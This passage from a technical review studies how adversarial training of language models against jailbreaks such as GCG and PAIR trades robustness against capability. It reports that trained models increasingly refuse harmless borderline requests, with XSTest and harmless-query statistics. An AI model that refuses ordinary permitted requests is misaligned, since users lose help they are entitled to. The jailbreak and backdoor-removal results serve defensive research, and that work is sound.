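In the image experiments, more data raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Here, more data improved robustness but did not reduce over-refusal. Training on one prompt per behaviour lowered XSTest compliance by about 26 points, and adding the other 15 prompts did not change that loss.

A shortage of data could still be part of the reason for the loss, because Hu and colleagues added only harmful prompts, whereas generated images cover every class. In the linear example, any number of further inputs along the direction $(1,1,0)$ would leave the error at 2.5, but the single input $(0,1,0)$ would remove it. The equivalent for refusal is a harmless prompt that shares superficial features with harmful ones. The experiments of Gupta, López-Ávila, Lu, Xue and their colleagues fit this explanation, since adding such prompts reduced over-refusal with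 a much smaller drop in safety than a threshold shift would have caused.

Over-refusal did fall between models of equal robustness. A developer who is satisfied with the robustness of the one-prompt model could train on 16 prompts and then give the retain loss more weight, which would reduce refusals but let more attacks succeed. The trade-off curves for DAT suggest that this works. Forecasts should therefore assume that more harmful prompts leave over-refusal unchanged if the training recipe is fixed, but can assume some improvement if the level of robustness is fixed.

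### Is the KL penalty a form of self-training?

Like robust self-training, the KL penalty copies the original model's answers on clean inputs, so the guarantee for self-training might carry over. For small changes to the weights, the two penalties even have the same form:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta_0}\,\|\,P_\theta\big]\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's answers to the retain prompts. It plays the role of $\Sigma$. Both penalties allow large changes that hardly affect the answers and resist small ones that affect them a lot.

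Robust self-training also attacks the unlabelled inputs, while the KL penalty uses only clean harmless prompts. Raghunathan and colleagues report that image classifiers need both the clean and the adversarial loss on unlabelled data. Leaving out the adversarial loss should matter less for refusal, because nobody requires robust answers to harmless prompts. The geometric argument about clean error also still holds, since dropping a requirement can't exclude the true rule. However, none of the CIFAR-10 experiments in the table combines attacks on the labelled images with copying only clean answers on the unlabelled ones.

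A more serious difference is that the proof assumes the unlabelled inputs vary in the same way as the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose the second feature in the linear example is always zero in the unlabelled data. The penalty then does not depend on the second coefficient, and the method picks the rule $(0,1,1)$. This rule agrees perfectly with the ordinary one on the unlabelled data, but its error on real inputs is $1+9=10$, four times as high as with no self-training.

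Hu and colleagues' result for CAT on Llama 3 8B looks like a milder version of this. Their retain prompts were ordinary UltraChat conversations, and the KL penalty seems to have protected the model's MMLU score but not its behavior on borderline prompts. A shifted refusal threshold would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't confirm the analogy.

A better test would be to train with and without borderline harmless prompts in the KL data. The original model supplies the answers, so nobody would have to write them. If the analogy holds, adding these prompts should raise compliance without making attacks more successful. If attacks succeed more often by the amount that a threshold shift predicts, the conflict is real and more harmless data won't resolve it.

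Even in the best case, copying has a limit that the linear example doesn't show. In that example, self-training improved on the ordinary rule because the perturbed input contained new information about the first feature. Harmful prompts paired with refusals contain little information about which harmless prompts the model should answer. The untouched Llama 3 8B already declined a third of the XSTest prompts, so a model that copies it perfectly will decline them too.

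## Using theorems proved for transformers

The theorems so far apply to classifiers in general and don't account for how a transformer computes its answer. A few recent papers prove results about transformers, and one analyses continuous adversarial training (CAT) directly. The proofs assume a transformer much simpler than any chat model, working on tasks much simpler than refusal. Some of the papers also mainly explain robustness, so we have to work out what their formulas imply for clean performance.

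### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually translate it.

Theorists study in-context learning with numbers instead of words. The prompt contains $N$ example inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, followed by a query $x_q$ without a label. In the regression version, each prompt has its own hidden vector $w$, the labels are $y_i=w^\top x_i$, and the model has to predict $w^\top x_q$.

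The theory also simplifies the transformer. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to one. After training, a single layer of this kind computes

$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} A\,x_q$$

The average in brackets is a rough estimate of $w$, and the matrix $A$ depends on the trained weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there are many examples, the average is almost exactly $w$, and the best $A$ is the identity matrix. Adversarial training perturbs the prompts and may lead to a different $A$. The clean cost is the extra error this $A$ causes on unperturbed prompts.

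### What embedding-space training does to the predictions

Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix $W$ to this model, so that attention sees $Wx_i$ instead of $x_i$. During training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$ but leaves the query alone. The exact worst-case loss is hard to minimise, so they minimise an upper bound on it. Given certain starting weights, the trained model predicts

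$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W^\top\Big(W\,\Gamma_N\Lambda\, W^\top+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2 I\Big)^{-1}W\Lambda\,x_q$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs, $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of their variances, and $\Gamma_N$ approaches $\Lambda$ as the number of examples grows.

The paper uses this formula to study robustness, but it also gives the clean cost. Take one input with variance 1, many examples, and a fixed embedding weight $W$. The average in brackets is then $w$, and the formula becomes

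$$\hat y=\frac{W^2}{W^2+\epsilon^2}\;w\,x_q$$

The correct answer is $w\,x_q$, so adversarial training shrinks every prediction by the same factor. The table gives the clean error as a share of the variance of the correct answers.

| $\epsilon/W$ | Prediction as a share of the correct answer (%) | Clean squared error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 4 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
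| 2 | 20 | 64 |

At small radii, doubling $\epsilon$ multiplies the clean error by about 16, so the error is far from linear in the radius, as in the Gaussian classification example.

The factor also falls as the number of inputs grows. With $d$ uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and an embedding that multiplies each by $W$, it becomes $W^2/(W^2+d\epsilon^2)$. At $W=1$ and $d=100$, a radius of only 0.1 halves the predictions.

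But the smooth shrinkage comes from the upper bound, not from the attack itself. In the one-input case we can calculate the exact worst-case loss for predictors of this form. If the model predicts a share $s$ of the correct answer, with $s$ between 0 and 1, its worst-case error relative to that answer is

$$1-s\left(1-\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\epsilon}{W}\right)$$

When $\epsilon$ is below about $1.25\,W$, the error under attack is smallest at $s=1$, so exact adversarial training wouldn't shrink the predictions. Above that radius, the error is smallest at $s=0$, where the model ignores its examples. At $W=\epsilon=1$, halving the predictions raises the clean squared error from 0 to 25% of the variance and the error under attack from 64% to 81%. The formula for the trained model can therefore predict an increase in clean error that a better optimiser would avoid.

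### A robustness bound that doesn't cover usefulness

Fu and Wang's main theorem limits the error when an adversary perturbs the inputs themselves, not their embeddings. The adversary can change the last $M$ of the $N$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. If the embedding has no more dimensions than the input, then

$$R_{\text{rob}}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

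Here $\sigma_i(W)$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest. The $O$ notation omits constants. The first term shrinks as the training radius $\epsilon$ grows, and Fu and Wang use this to explain why perturbing embeddings also protects against attacks on the text.

The bound doesn't measure clean performance, and a useless model would satisfy it. As $\epsilon$ grows without limit and $W$ stays fixed, the predictions shrink to zero. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attacks on its examples because it doesn't use them, and its error is a constant that fits within the last term. This is the regression equivalent of a chat model that refuses every request. Lowering the bound on robust error is therefore no evidence that the model stays useful.

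The experiments can't show how robustness or usefulness changes with the radius either, because Fu and Wang trained all six chat models at the same radius.

A further difference from chat models is that the adversary attacks every training task, and there is no retain loss. We can add one to the one-input example by giving the squared error on unattacked prompts a weight $\lambda$, relative to the corresponding term in Fu and Wang's upper bound. The best share is then

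$$s=\frac{1+\lambda}{1+\lambda+\epsilon^2/W^2}$$

With $W=\epsilon=1$, the model's prediction is 50% of the correct answer without a retain loss, 67% at $\lambda=1$ and 91% at $\lambda=9$. Some error remains at any $\lambda$ because this small model has to treat attacked and unattacked prompts the same way. A chat model can usually distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the formula should overstate the damage to questions that look nothing like harmful requests.

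### Can the model escape by rescaling its embeddings?

The calculation above holds $W$ fixed, but Fu and Wang's model also trains its embedding matrix. Once the other weights have adjusted to a given $W$, the training loss in the one-input case is

$$\frac{2\epsilon^2}{W^2+\epsilon^2}$$

This loss falls steadily as $W$ grows, so training always favours a larger embedding. At $\epsilon=1$, raising $W$ from 1 to 10 cuts the loss from 1 to 0.02 and brings the predictions back to 99% of the correct answer. With more inputs, multiplying $W$ by a factor still has the same effect on the prediction formula as dividing $\epsilon$ by that factor.

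Rescaling removes the drop in clean performance, but it also removes the protection. An attacker who changes the input changes $x$, and a larger $W$ magnifies that change along with everything else. The fraction in the bound barely depends on $\epsilon$ once all the singular values are much larger than $\epsilon$.

Normalisation layers make this escape easier in a real transformer. In Llama models, every attention and feed-forward layer first divides the residual-stream vector by its size. If all the embeddings become ten times longer, this division cancels the change for clean inputs but makes a perturbation of fixed length ten times weaker.

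Enlarging only the embeddings would change the model's behaviour, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream and those updates would become smaller relative to the stream. To preserve the behaviour, training would also have to enlarge every layer's output weights by the same factor as the embeddings. A KL retain loss wouldn't penalise this, since the model's answers would stay the same.

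Limits on the weights are a more serious obstacle. Weight decay penalises large weights. LoRA adapters can add only a low-rank change to each weight matrix, so they can't multiply a whole matrix by ten, which is a full-rank change. Fu and Wang applied LoRA to the embeddings and to the query and key matrices, which determine where each token attends, but not to the matrices that write updates to the residual stream. Uniform rescaling was therefore impossible in their chat models. LoRA could still scale up a few important directions, such as the refusal direction.

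If the developer sets the radius as a fraction of the average embedding length and the code computes it only once, at the start of training, enlarging all the embeddings can shrink the effective radius. But enlarging them has no such effect if the code recomputes the radius during training.

These arguments come from the architecture rather than from experiments, but a developer can easily test them by recording the average length of the perturbed vectors and of the refusal direction before and after training. If both have doubled, an attack of the same radius is half as strong relative to them as it was at the start. A small capability loss in such a run would be weak evidence of how much capability a model loses when it becomes truly robust.

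### A clean cost that more examples don't remove

Kumano studies classification instead of regression, and directly proves a loss of clean accuracy. Each task has two classes with normal distributions, and the transformer is given labelled examples of both before it classifies a query. The adversary perturbs only the query. The tasks' means and covariances differ only by a random rotation, so the model has to infer from the prompt which directions matter.

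With enough layers, the adversarially trained transformer approaches the best possible robust accuracy on tasks it has never seen, even though all the examples in the prompt are clean. Its excess error under attack is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

where $T$ is the number of training tasks and $N$ the number of examples per prompt. It does this by reproducing the robust Gaussian rule, so it inherits that rule's clean cost, and even unlimited tasks and examples don't remove it.

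Kumano tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions and an attack radius of 0.8, about 41% of the length of the class mean. The models had ten layers and trained on 1,000 tasks. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Examples per prompt | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
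| 10 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| 50 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 52.8 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 93.6 | 45.1 | 76.6 |
| 500 | 98.7 | 94.1 | 39.6 | 77.5 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 94.0 | 45.1 | 77.6 |

There was no measurable loss in clean accuracy with ten examples, but a loss of about 4.5 points with 100 or more. More data helped both models, but it helped the standard one more, because only that model could use the accurate but fragile features. A developer who measured the loss with little data would therefore be wrong to expect more data to shrink it, as it would if a shortage of data were the cause.

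The experiment also allows a rare check of a forecast. With Kumano's means and variances, the formulas for the Gaussian case predict 99.3% clean accuracy for the best standard rule, and 94.3% clean and 77.8% attacked accuracy for the best robust rule. Given 500 or more examples, the adversarially trained transformers came within half a percentage point of both robust-rule figures. The forecast was much less accurate for the standard models under attack. The formula predicts about 5%, but they scored around 40% to 45%, so they evidently hadn't fully learned the fragile rule. For a chat model, the means and variances would have to be estimated, which is the difficult part.

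### Why robust prediction takes more examples

Kumano also proves that, to come within a fixed distance of the best possible accuracy, standard prediction needs one example in the prompt and robust prediction needs on the order of $\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues have a similar result for the number of examples in the training set.

The theorem requires an attack almost as strong as the signal. In $d$ dimensions, the class mean has length of order $\sqrt d$, and the adversary can cancel all but a roughly constant amount of it as $d$ grows. In 4,096 dimensions, the mean might have length 64 and the attack length 63.

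Under these conditions, needing more examples for robustness doesn't imply a lasting loss of clean accuracy. The proof uses one simple predictor for both clean and robust classification, which averages the labelled examples and compares the query with that average. Its clean error approaches zero as $d$ grows, even with a single example, and its robust accuracy comes close to the best possible once it has enough examples. The $\sqrt d$ gap is therefore not a prediction that a chat model will lose knowledge.

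### The same comparison on images

The proofs cover only linear attention, so Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on photographs. Each prompt contained 50 examples from each of two classes, and the model had to classify further images from the same two classes. None of the test classes appeared in training. The models received each image compressed to a list of 512 numbers, and the adversary perturbed the list for the image being classified, not its pixels.

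| Dataset | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4 | 67.0 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0 | 74.6 | 23.8 | 62.4 |

On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose by 25 points and clean accuracy fell by 10. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose by 39 points and clean accuracy fell by only about 3. Even that loss is uncertain, because results varied by nearly 4 points between runs. Both experiments used the same architecture and attack radius, so neither architecture nor radius alone predicts the loss of clean accuracy.

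The adversarial models started from the weights of the standard ones, just as latent adversarial training starts from a finished chat model. Starting from a capable model evidently doesn't guarantee a small drop in capability. However, the training attacked every query and had no separate retain loss, so the Tiny ImageNet figure is a poor guide to what happens on harmless prompts that nobody attacks.

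An earlier paper by Kumano, Hiroshi Kera and Toshihiko Yamasaki (2026), *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, began this line of work with a single layer of linear attention. According to Fu and Wang, it shows that adversarially pretrained transformers focus more on robust features, so they can handle new tasks robustly without further adversarial training. Features in its data have only two strengths, large and small. If the model relies on the large ones, the accuracy it loses on clean inputs should depend on how much the small ones would have added, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues.

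The earlier theorems don't quantify that loss of accuracy because, as Kumano points out, they bound only the expected margin, the model's average score in favour of the correct label. A few very confident correct answers can raise this average even when many other answers are wrong, so it doesn't determine accuracy.

### Robustness at little cost

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller conflict. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on the regression task. Most had eight layers, and each prompt had 40 examples with 20 numbers per input. The adversary tried to force a particular wrong prediction by changing the inputs, labels, or both in a few of the examples.

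By replacing one example, an adversary can provably make a single layer of linear attention predict any number. The GPT-2-style models were also vulnerable, but much less so after adversarial training. Training against attacks on three examples also protected them against attacks on seven. Adding adversarial training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start.

Clean accuracy fell moderately when training used attacks on labels, but very little when it used attacks on inputs or on both. The moderate drop must reflect what the model managed to learn, not an unavoidable conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. The labels contain no noise, so any 20 intact examples normally determine the hidden vector exactly. With three of 40 examples corrupted, that vector still fits the other 37, and no other vector can fit 37 of the 40. A perfect learner could therefore find it with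 or without an attack on the prompt.

Fu and Wang's adversary changes every example slightly, while Anwar and colleagues' adversary changes a few examples by any amount. A model can defend against the latter by ignoring examples that don't fit the rest, which doesn't reduce its accuracy on a clean prompt, where all the examples fit. Latent adversarial training usually perturbs every token of the harmful prompt, so Fu and Wang's setting is the closer match. GCG leaves the request intact, so it looks more like Anwar and colleagues' setting.

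Their results also cast doubt on using linear attention as a stand-in for real transformers. They calculated attacks that make the linear model output any chosen prediction, then tried them on the GPT-2-style models. The attacks increased the error but didn't produce the chosen predictions. Fu and Wang defend their choice by citing evidence that linear and ordinary attention have similar properties. That may hold for ordinary training, but the two kinds of model respond differently to attacks, and how much adversarial training harms performance on clean inputs depends on that response. Anwar and colleagues warn that linear regression is a simple task, so the small loss in clean performance they found may not carry over to harder ones.

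### Adding vectors while the model is running

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves results about full-sized language models by making assumptions about their activations instead of simplifying their architecture. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model is running, without changing the weights, for example to make the model refuse more often. The coefficient $r$ sets the vector's length.

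They measure alignment as the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one, which gives a number $B$ between −1 and 1. If $B_0$ is the value without steering, then

$$B_r\;\ge\;\tanh\big(a\,r+\operatorname{arctanh}B_0\big)$$

for some positive constant $a$. Unless $B_0$ is close to −1 or 1, this lower limit at first rises roughly in a straight line as $r$ grows. Helpfulness is the probability $P$ of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If it starts at $P_0$, then with high probability

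$$P_r\;\le\;\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-q)\big(1+\tfrac12c^2r^2\big)}$$

Here $q$ is the small probability the model gives to tokens outside its top few, $c$ measures how strongly steering disturbs unrelated answers, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the question.

The theorems rest on three assumptions:

- The final layer's activations move by an amount proportional to $r$.
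- For the behaviour that steering targets, this movement raises the scores of all acceptable answers relative to all unacceptable ones.
- For unrelated questions, the movement is random with respect to the most likely answers.

The last assumption explains why the loss is quadratic. A random change raises the score of a wrong answer about as often as it lowers it, so to a first approximation the effects cancel. But probabilities depend exponentially on scores, and a rise of $z$ adds slightly more probability than a fall of $z$ removes:

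$$\frac{e^{z}+e^{-z}}{2}\approx1+\frac{z^2}{2}$$

Wrong answers therefore gain probability on average, and the gain grows with the square of the disturbance. A small steering vector can noticeably improve alignment while barely reducing helpfulness.

### How well the quadratic curve fits

Wolf and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, using steering vectors for harmfulness and racism. They measured the probability of the correct option on MMLU questions about international law, medical genetics and computer science. This probability was highest near $r=0$ and fell along a roughly parabolic curve on both sides. At $r=2.5$, steering had already reversed the model's behaviour with only a modest loss on MMLU. Scores on a programming test followed a similar curve.

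The bound is less impressive as a forecasting tool. Fitting it to the MMLU curves gave values of $c$ from 0.33 to 0.66, while direct measurements of the disturbance gave 0.1 to 0.4. The loss at small $r$ scales with $c^2$, so the predicted loss differs by a factor of about 44 between the lowest and highest of these values.

The upper bound is also well above the true score when there is no steering. In the paper's experiments, $\alpha$ was at most 0.5 and $q$ was about 0.1. With those values and $c=0.5$, the bound for a model that starts at 60% is 77% without steering and 65% at $r=2.5$, so the theorem does not guarantee any loss at $r=2.5$. The bound drops below the starting score only at about $r=3.1$, or between 2.4 and 4.7 over the fitted range of $c$. The evidence for a quadratic loss at small coefficients comes from the measured curves and the cancellation argument, not from the inequality.

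### Why training may behave differently

The theorem doesn't support substituting the training radius $\epsilon$ for $r$ to predict that latent adversarial training reduces capability in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Steering adds its vector to every prompt, including harmless ones, for as long as the model is in use, whereas latent adversarial training perturbs only harmful prompts, and only during training.

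Training also changes the weights to lower the whole loss. The retain loss penalises changes that disturb answers to harmless questions, so the disturbance needn't be random. Wolf and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary fine-tuning. They relate a single step of preference training to a small steering step, but argue that many small steps affecting several behaviours needn't add up to random noise. They think this gives fine-tuning an advantage in preserving helpfulness.

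Part of the argument may still hold if we apply it to $\delta$, the change that training causes in the final-layer activations on harmless prompts. If $\delta$ is small and unrelated to the right answer, the loss on knowledge questions should grow with $\|\delta\|^2$. But if training has moved a borderline prompt's activations towards refusal, the first-order effects on refusal don't cancel, so the refusal probability should rise roughly in proportion to $\|\delta\|$. This would fit Yi and colleagues' results on Llama 3 8B, where refusals of borderline prompts rose sharply while MMLU scores hardly changed.

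A developer could test both predictions by saving several checkpoints during one training run and measuring the MMLU score, the refusal rate on borderline prompts, and $\|\delta\|$ on harmless prompts at each one. If the two curves have the predicted shapes, the developer could use the early checkpoints to forecast the later ones. The forecast would still need an estimate of how far a given training radius moves the activations on harmless prompts, which none of these theorems provides.

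## Choosing training settings that lower the cost

Most of the guidance on which settings to use comes from experiments, because developers can't derive the settings from the theorems. Many of these experiments compare only a few training runs and change several settings at once, but they still provide evidence about where to perturb the model, how strongly, and what to train on alongside the attacks.

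### Where to perturb

Casper and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned models for image classification, text classification and text generation while perturbing either the input (the token embeddings, for language models) or a hidden layer. As a control, they trained models with random noise of the same size in the hidden layer. They repeated the training at several perturbation radii and compared the best combinations of clean and robust performance each method reached.

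On ImageNet, LAT produced all of the best combinations when models were tested on 18 kinds of attack that weren't used in training. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's overall advantage was only about 1%. LAT was at least as good as embedding attacks at reducing undesirable text from Llama 2 7B. For removing backdoors, LAT worked better with one training dataset and embedding attacks worked better with another, although the backdoors were the same.

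This comparison somewhat favours LAT because LAT had more chances to do well. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one with good clean and robust results, whereas input attacks have no layer to choose. They also used untargeted attacks on ordinary training examples, so their results don't show how much over-refusal comes from attacking only harmful prompts.

In their language models, the best layers to perturb were early, at layer 3 of 24 in the classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2. An early layer also makes sense for refusal, because the answer's tokens can then attend to fewer unperturbed activations. But Abbas and colleagues perturbed only layer 4 and found that refusal became concentrated in fewer directions. Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers after trying other choices, so that setting is a reasonable starting point.

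Four layers need four radii, and testing every combination of five values for each would take 625 training runs. Setting every radius to the same fraction of the average activation length at its layer leaves one number to tune. This is mainly a convenience. Casper and colleagues tried a related correction, which adjusts for how much each neuron's activation varies, and saw no clear difference in results.

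The random-noise control can also help spot a bad choice of layer. If noise of the same length makes harmful answers almost as likely as the optimised perturbation does, optimising the perturbation adds little at that layer. Training there could disturb the model without making it much more robust.

### How strong to make the attack

The radius is only one of the limits on an attack. If a search takes $K$ steps and each step moves a token's embedding by a distance $\eta$, then

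$$\|\delta\|\le\min(\epsilon,\;K\eta)$$

Fu and Wang used ten steps of length 0.01 and a radius of 0.05, so their search could reach the edge of the allowed region in five steps. Raising the radius above 0.1 would have changed nothing unless they also used more or longer steps. Hu and colleagues used 20 steps of size 0.1 and set practically no limit on the radius. If their code scales each step in the same way, a token could move by up to 2.0, which is 40 times as far as in Fu and Wang's experiments.

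Fu and Wang used one radius in all their main experiments, but they also trained Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5 7B at seven radii from 0 to 0.1. As the radius grew, Vicuna's win rate after CAT fell rapidly, and Qwen's results were also very sensitive to the radius. They call these results preliminary. A sweep like this is worth copying because the run at radius zero also provides the refusal-training baseline.

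For their trade-off curves, Hu and colleagues varied the number of attack steps and the weight of the KL penalty together. A stronger attack with a heavier penalty can produce the same compliance as a weaker attack with a lighter one, which makes their main results hard to interpret. They write that they tuned all settings on CAT and transferred them to DAT, but the published settings for the two methods differ. On Llama 3 8B, the KL penalty had a weight of 0.45 for DAT and 0.25 for CAT. The two models had identical XSTest scores, and the heavier penalty may have helped DAT match CAT's score. On Qwen2.5 14B, the weights were equal, but DAT used 40 attack steps and CAT used 20. DAT's compliance was eight points lower, which could be due to the extra steps, the generated prompts or both.

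A practical approach is to start training with a weak attack and strengthen it until doing so no longer lowers the success rate of real text attacks. Beyond that point, a stronger training attack reduces capability without a visible benefit. In an extreme case from the prompt-injection experiments in *SecPO*, doubling the number of embedding steps hardly lowered attack success but sharply cut the MMLU-Pro score.

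### What to retain

Even without an attack, the KL penalty and fine-tuning on chats affect the model differently. The model is identical to the original at the start of training, so the KL penalty is zero and doesn't change it. Fine-tuning on another model's answers starts with a positive loss and changes the model immediately.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL penalty generally gave better results, but their published models don't provide a clean test because they used chat fine-tuning for Llama 2 and the KL penalty for Llama 3. To separate the effects, one would train the same model with each retain loss and no harmful prompts. Any drop in usefulness would then come from the retain loss.

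More retain data may not help if the data are a poor match for the model. In Fu and Wang's training, 56 of the 64 examples in each batch were ordinary chats and eight were attacks. Every model still became less useful, and Mistral lost most of its usefulness.

Loss cut-offs limit how much training keeps changing the model after it has learned to refuse. Training eases off once the harmful answer's probability falls to about 0.7% with Xhonneux and colleagues' away-loss threshold of −5, or about 5% with Fu and Wang's threshold of −3. These are probabilities for the whole answer if the code sums the loss over tokens, or typical probabilities per token if it averages the loss. The same threshold could therefore have quite different effects in different codebases.

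Hu and colleagues found that removing the cut-offs made their models more robust, but the models also refused many borderline prompts. It would be sensible to start with the cut-offs and remove them only if attacks still succeed too often. If the loss on harmful prompts has levelled off while refusals of borderline prompts keep rising, training has probably gone on too long.

### A penalty on the embedding matrix

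Fu and Wang derived another way to limit the damage from their robustness bound. The bound gets worse if some singular values of the embedding matrix are very large or the smallest is close to zero. They therefore added a penalty on the spread of these values:

$$\beta\sum_i\big(\sigma_i(W)-\bar\sigma(W)\big)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma(W)$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ is a weight. The table compares CAT with and without the penalty, in percent.

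| Model | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, with penalty | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, with penalty | PAIR success, CAT | PAIR success, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 36.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.8 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7 | 29.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 67.5 | 65.8 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1 | 74.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
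| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The win rate rose for two models, which also became easier to attack, and fell for the other four, which became harder to attack. This is what one would expect if the change in training had moved each model along its existing trade-off curve. The exchange was very favourable for Vicuna, which gained 28 points of win rate for an increase of four to eight points in attack success, but Llama 3 lost 16 points of win rate for very little extra protection.

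It isn't clear that the penalty caused these changes. Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 when they added the penalty, and the lower weight could by itself have helped Vicuna. As $\beta$ increased from 0.2 to 1.0, Vicuna's win rate varied between 57% and 70% with no steady trend. The spread of the singular values did shrink, but Fu and Wang note that the reduction may have been too small. Running CAT at the lower weight without the penalty would separate the two effects. Until that is done, the penalty is an option to test on each model, but there isn't enough evidence to assume in a forecast that it will reduce the capability loss.

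### Giving hard examples more weight

Adversarial training normally averages the loss over all harmful prompts, so a few prompts on which the attack works very well may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which gives these prompts more weight. If $L_i$ is the loss on prompt $i$ under attack, its weight is

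$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/T}}$$

The weights are nearly equal when $T$ is large and concentrate on the prompts with the highest loss as $T$ shrinks. For two prompts with losses of 1 and 3, the prompt with the higher loss gets 55% of the weight at $T=10$ and 88% at $T=1$. WARDEN either learns $T$ along with the model or recalculates it at every step. WARDEN works with any continuous method, including CAT and CAPO, the variant by Xhonneux and colleagues that needs no harmless dataset.

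The table shows some of the results as percentages. Attack success is an average over four kinds of attack, and the harmless queries are 40 simple requests.

| Model and method | Weighting | Attack success | Score on harmless queries | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Equal | 6.3 | 100 | 64.2 |
| | Learned $T$ | 0 | 65 | 63.6 |
| | Recalculated $T$ | 4.5 | 100 | 64.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | Equal | 22.6 | 97.5 | 58.2 |
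| | Learned $T$ | 19.8 | 55 | 56.4 |
| | Recalculated $T$ | 12.1 | 47.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | Equal | 44.1 | 97.5 | 51.5 |
| | Learned $T$ | 38.6 | 95 | 53.3 |
| | Recalculated $T$ | 20.6 | 95 | 52.4 |

On Mistral, recalculating $T$ halved the attack success rate with almost no loss of usefulness. On Zephyr, the same method more than halved the score on simple harmless queries, while MMLU fell by under two points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have considered both runs successful. Learning $T$ on Zephyr was a worse tradeoff, since it lowered attack success by only three points and the harmless score by more than 42.

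This weighting could plausibly cause over-refusal. The prompts with the highest loss may be those that look most like harmless requests, and Gupta and colleagues also saw more refusals when they trained on the prompts that were hardest for their model. CAPO may be especially prone to over-refusal because its training includes no harmless examples to counteract it.

CAT's own results also differed between two baselines in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The released CAT version of Llama 3 8B scored 85% on the harmless queries, and GCG succeeded against it 2.5% of the time. When the researchers retrained the model with the public code, it scored 100% and GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time. Each query or attacked behaviour counts for 2.5 points in these tests, so small differences mean little, but the 20-point gap in GCG's success rate is as large as many of the improvements papers attribute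 to new methods. Repeating the baseline with a few random seeds is therefore worthwhile before concluding that a setting reduces capability loss.

### Matching the model's answers to plain requests

Activation consistency training (ACT) avoids searching for a perturbation. It takes a harmful request in plain words and a jailbreak version of the same request, and trains the model to process the second like the first. Irpan and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested it on five reasoning models. The loss is

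$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{t}\big\|h_{\theta,t}^{(l)}(x_{\text{jailbreak}})-h_{\theta_0,t}^{(l)}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\|^2$$

The sum covers every layer $l$ and the last few tokens $t$ (typically about six) that both prompts share. These tokens belong to the chat format and mark where the answer begins. The original model, with weights $\theta_0$, provides the target activations. ACT's retain loss applies the same formula to harmless prompts, with the same prompt in both places.

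Because the training prompts are real text, ACT trains only on activations that some prompt produces. It also doesn't prescribe a particular refusal. Shah and colleagues compared it with a method that matches outputs instead of activations, by fine-tuning the model to give the answer it originally gave to the plain request, including the written reasoning. Both methods used about 100 pairs of harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts. The attacker in the table is a separate language model trained to break each defended model. All figures are percentages.

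| Model | MMLU, untouched | MMLU, outputs matched | MMLU, ACT | Attack success, untouched | Attack success, outputs matched | Attack success, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
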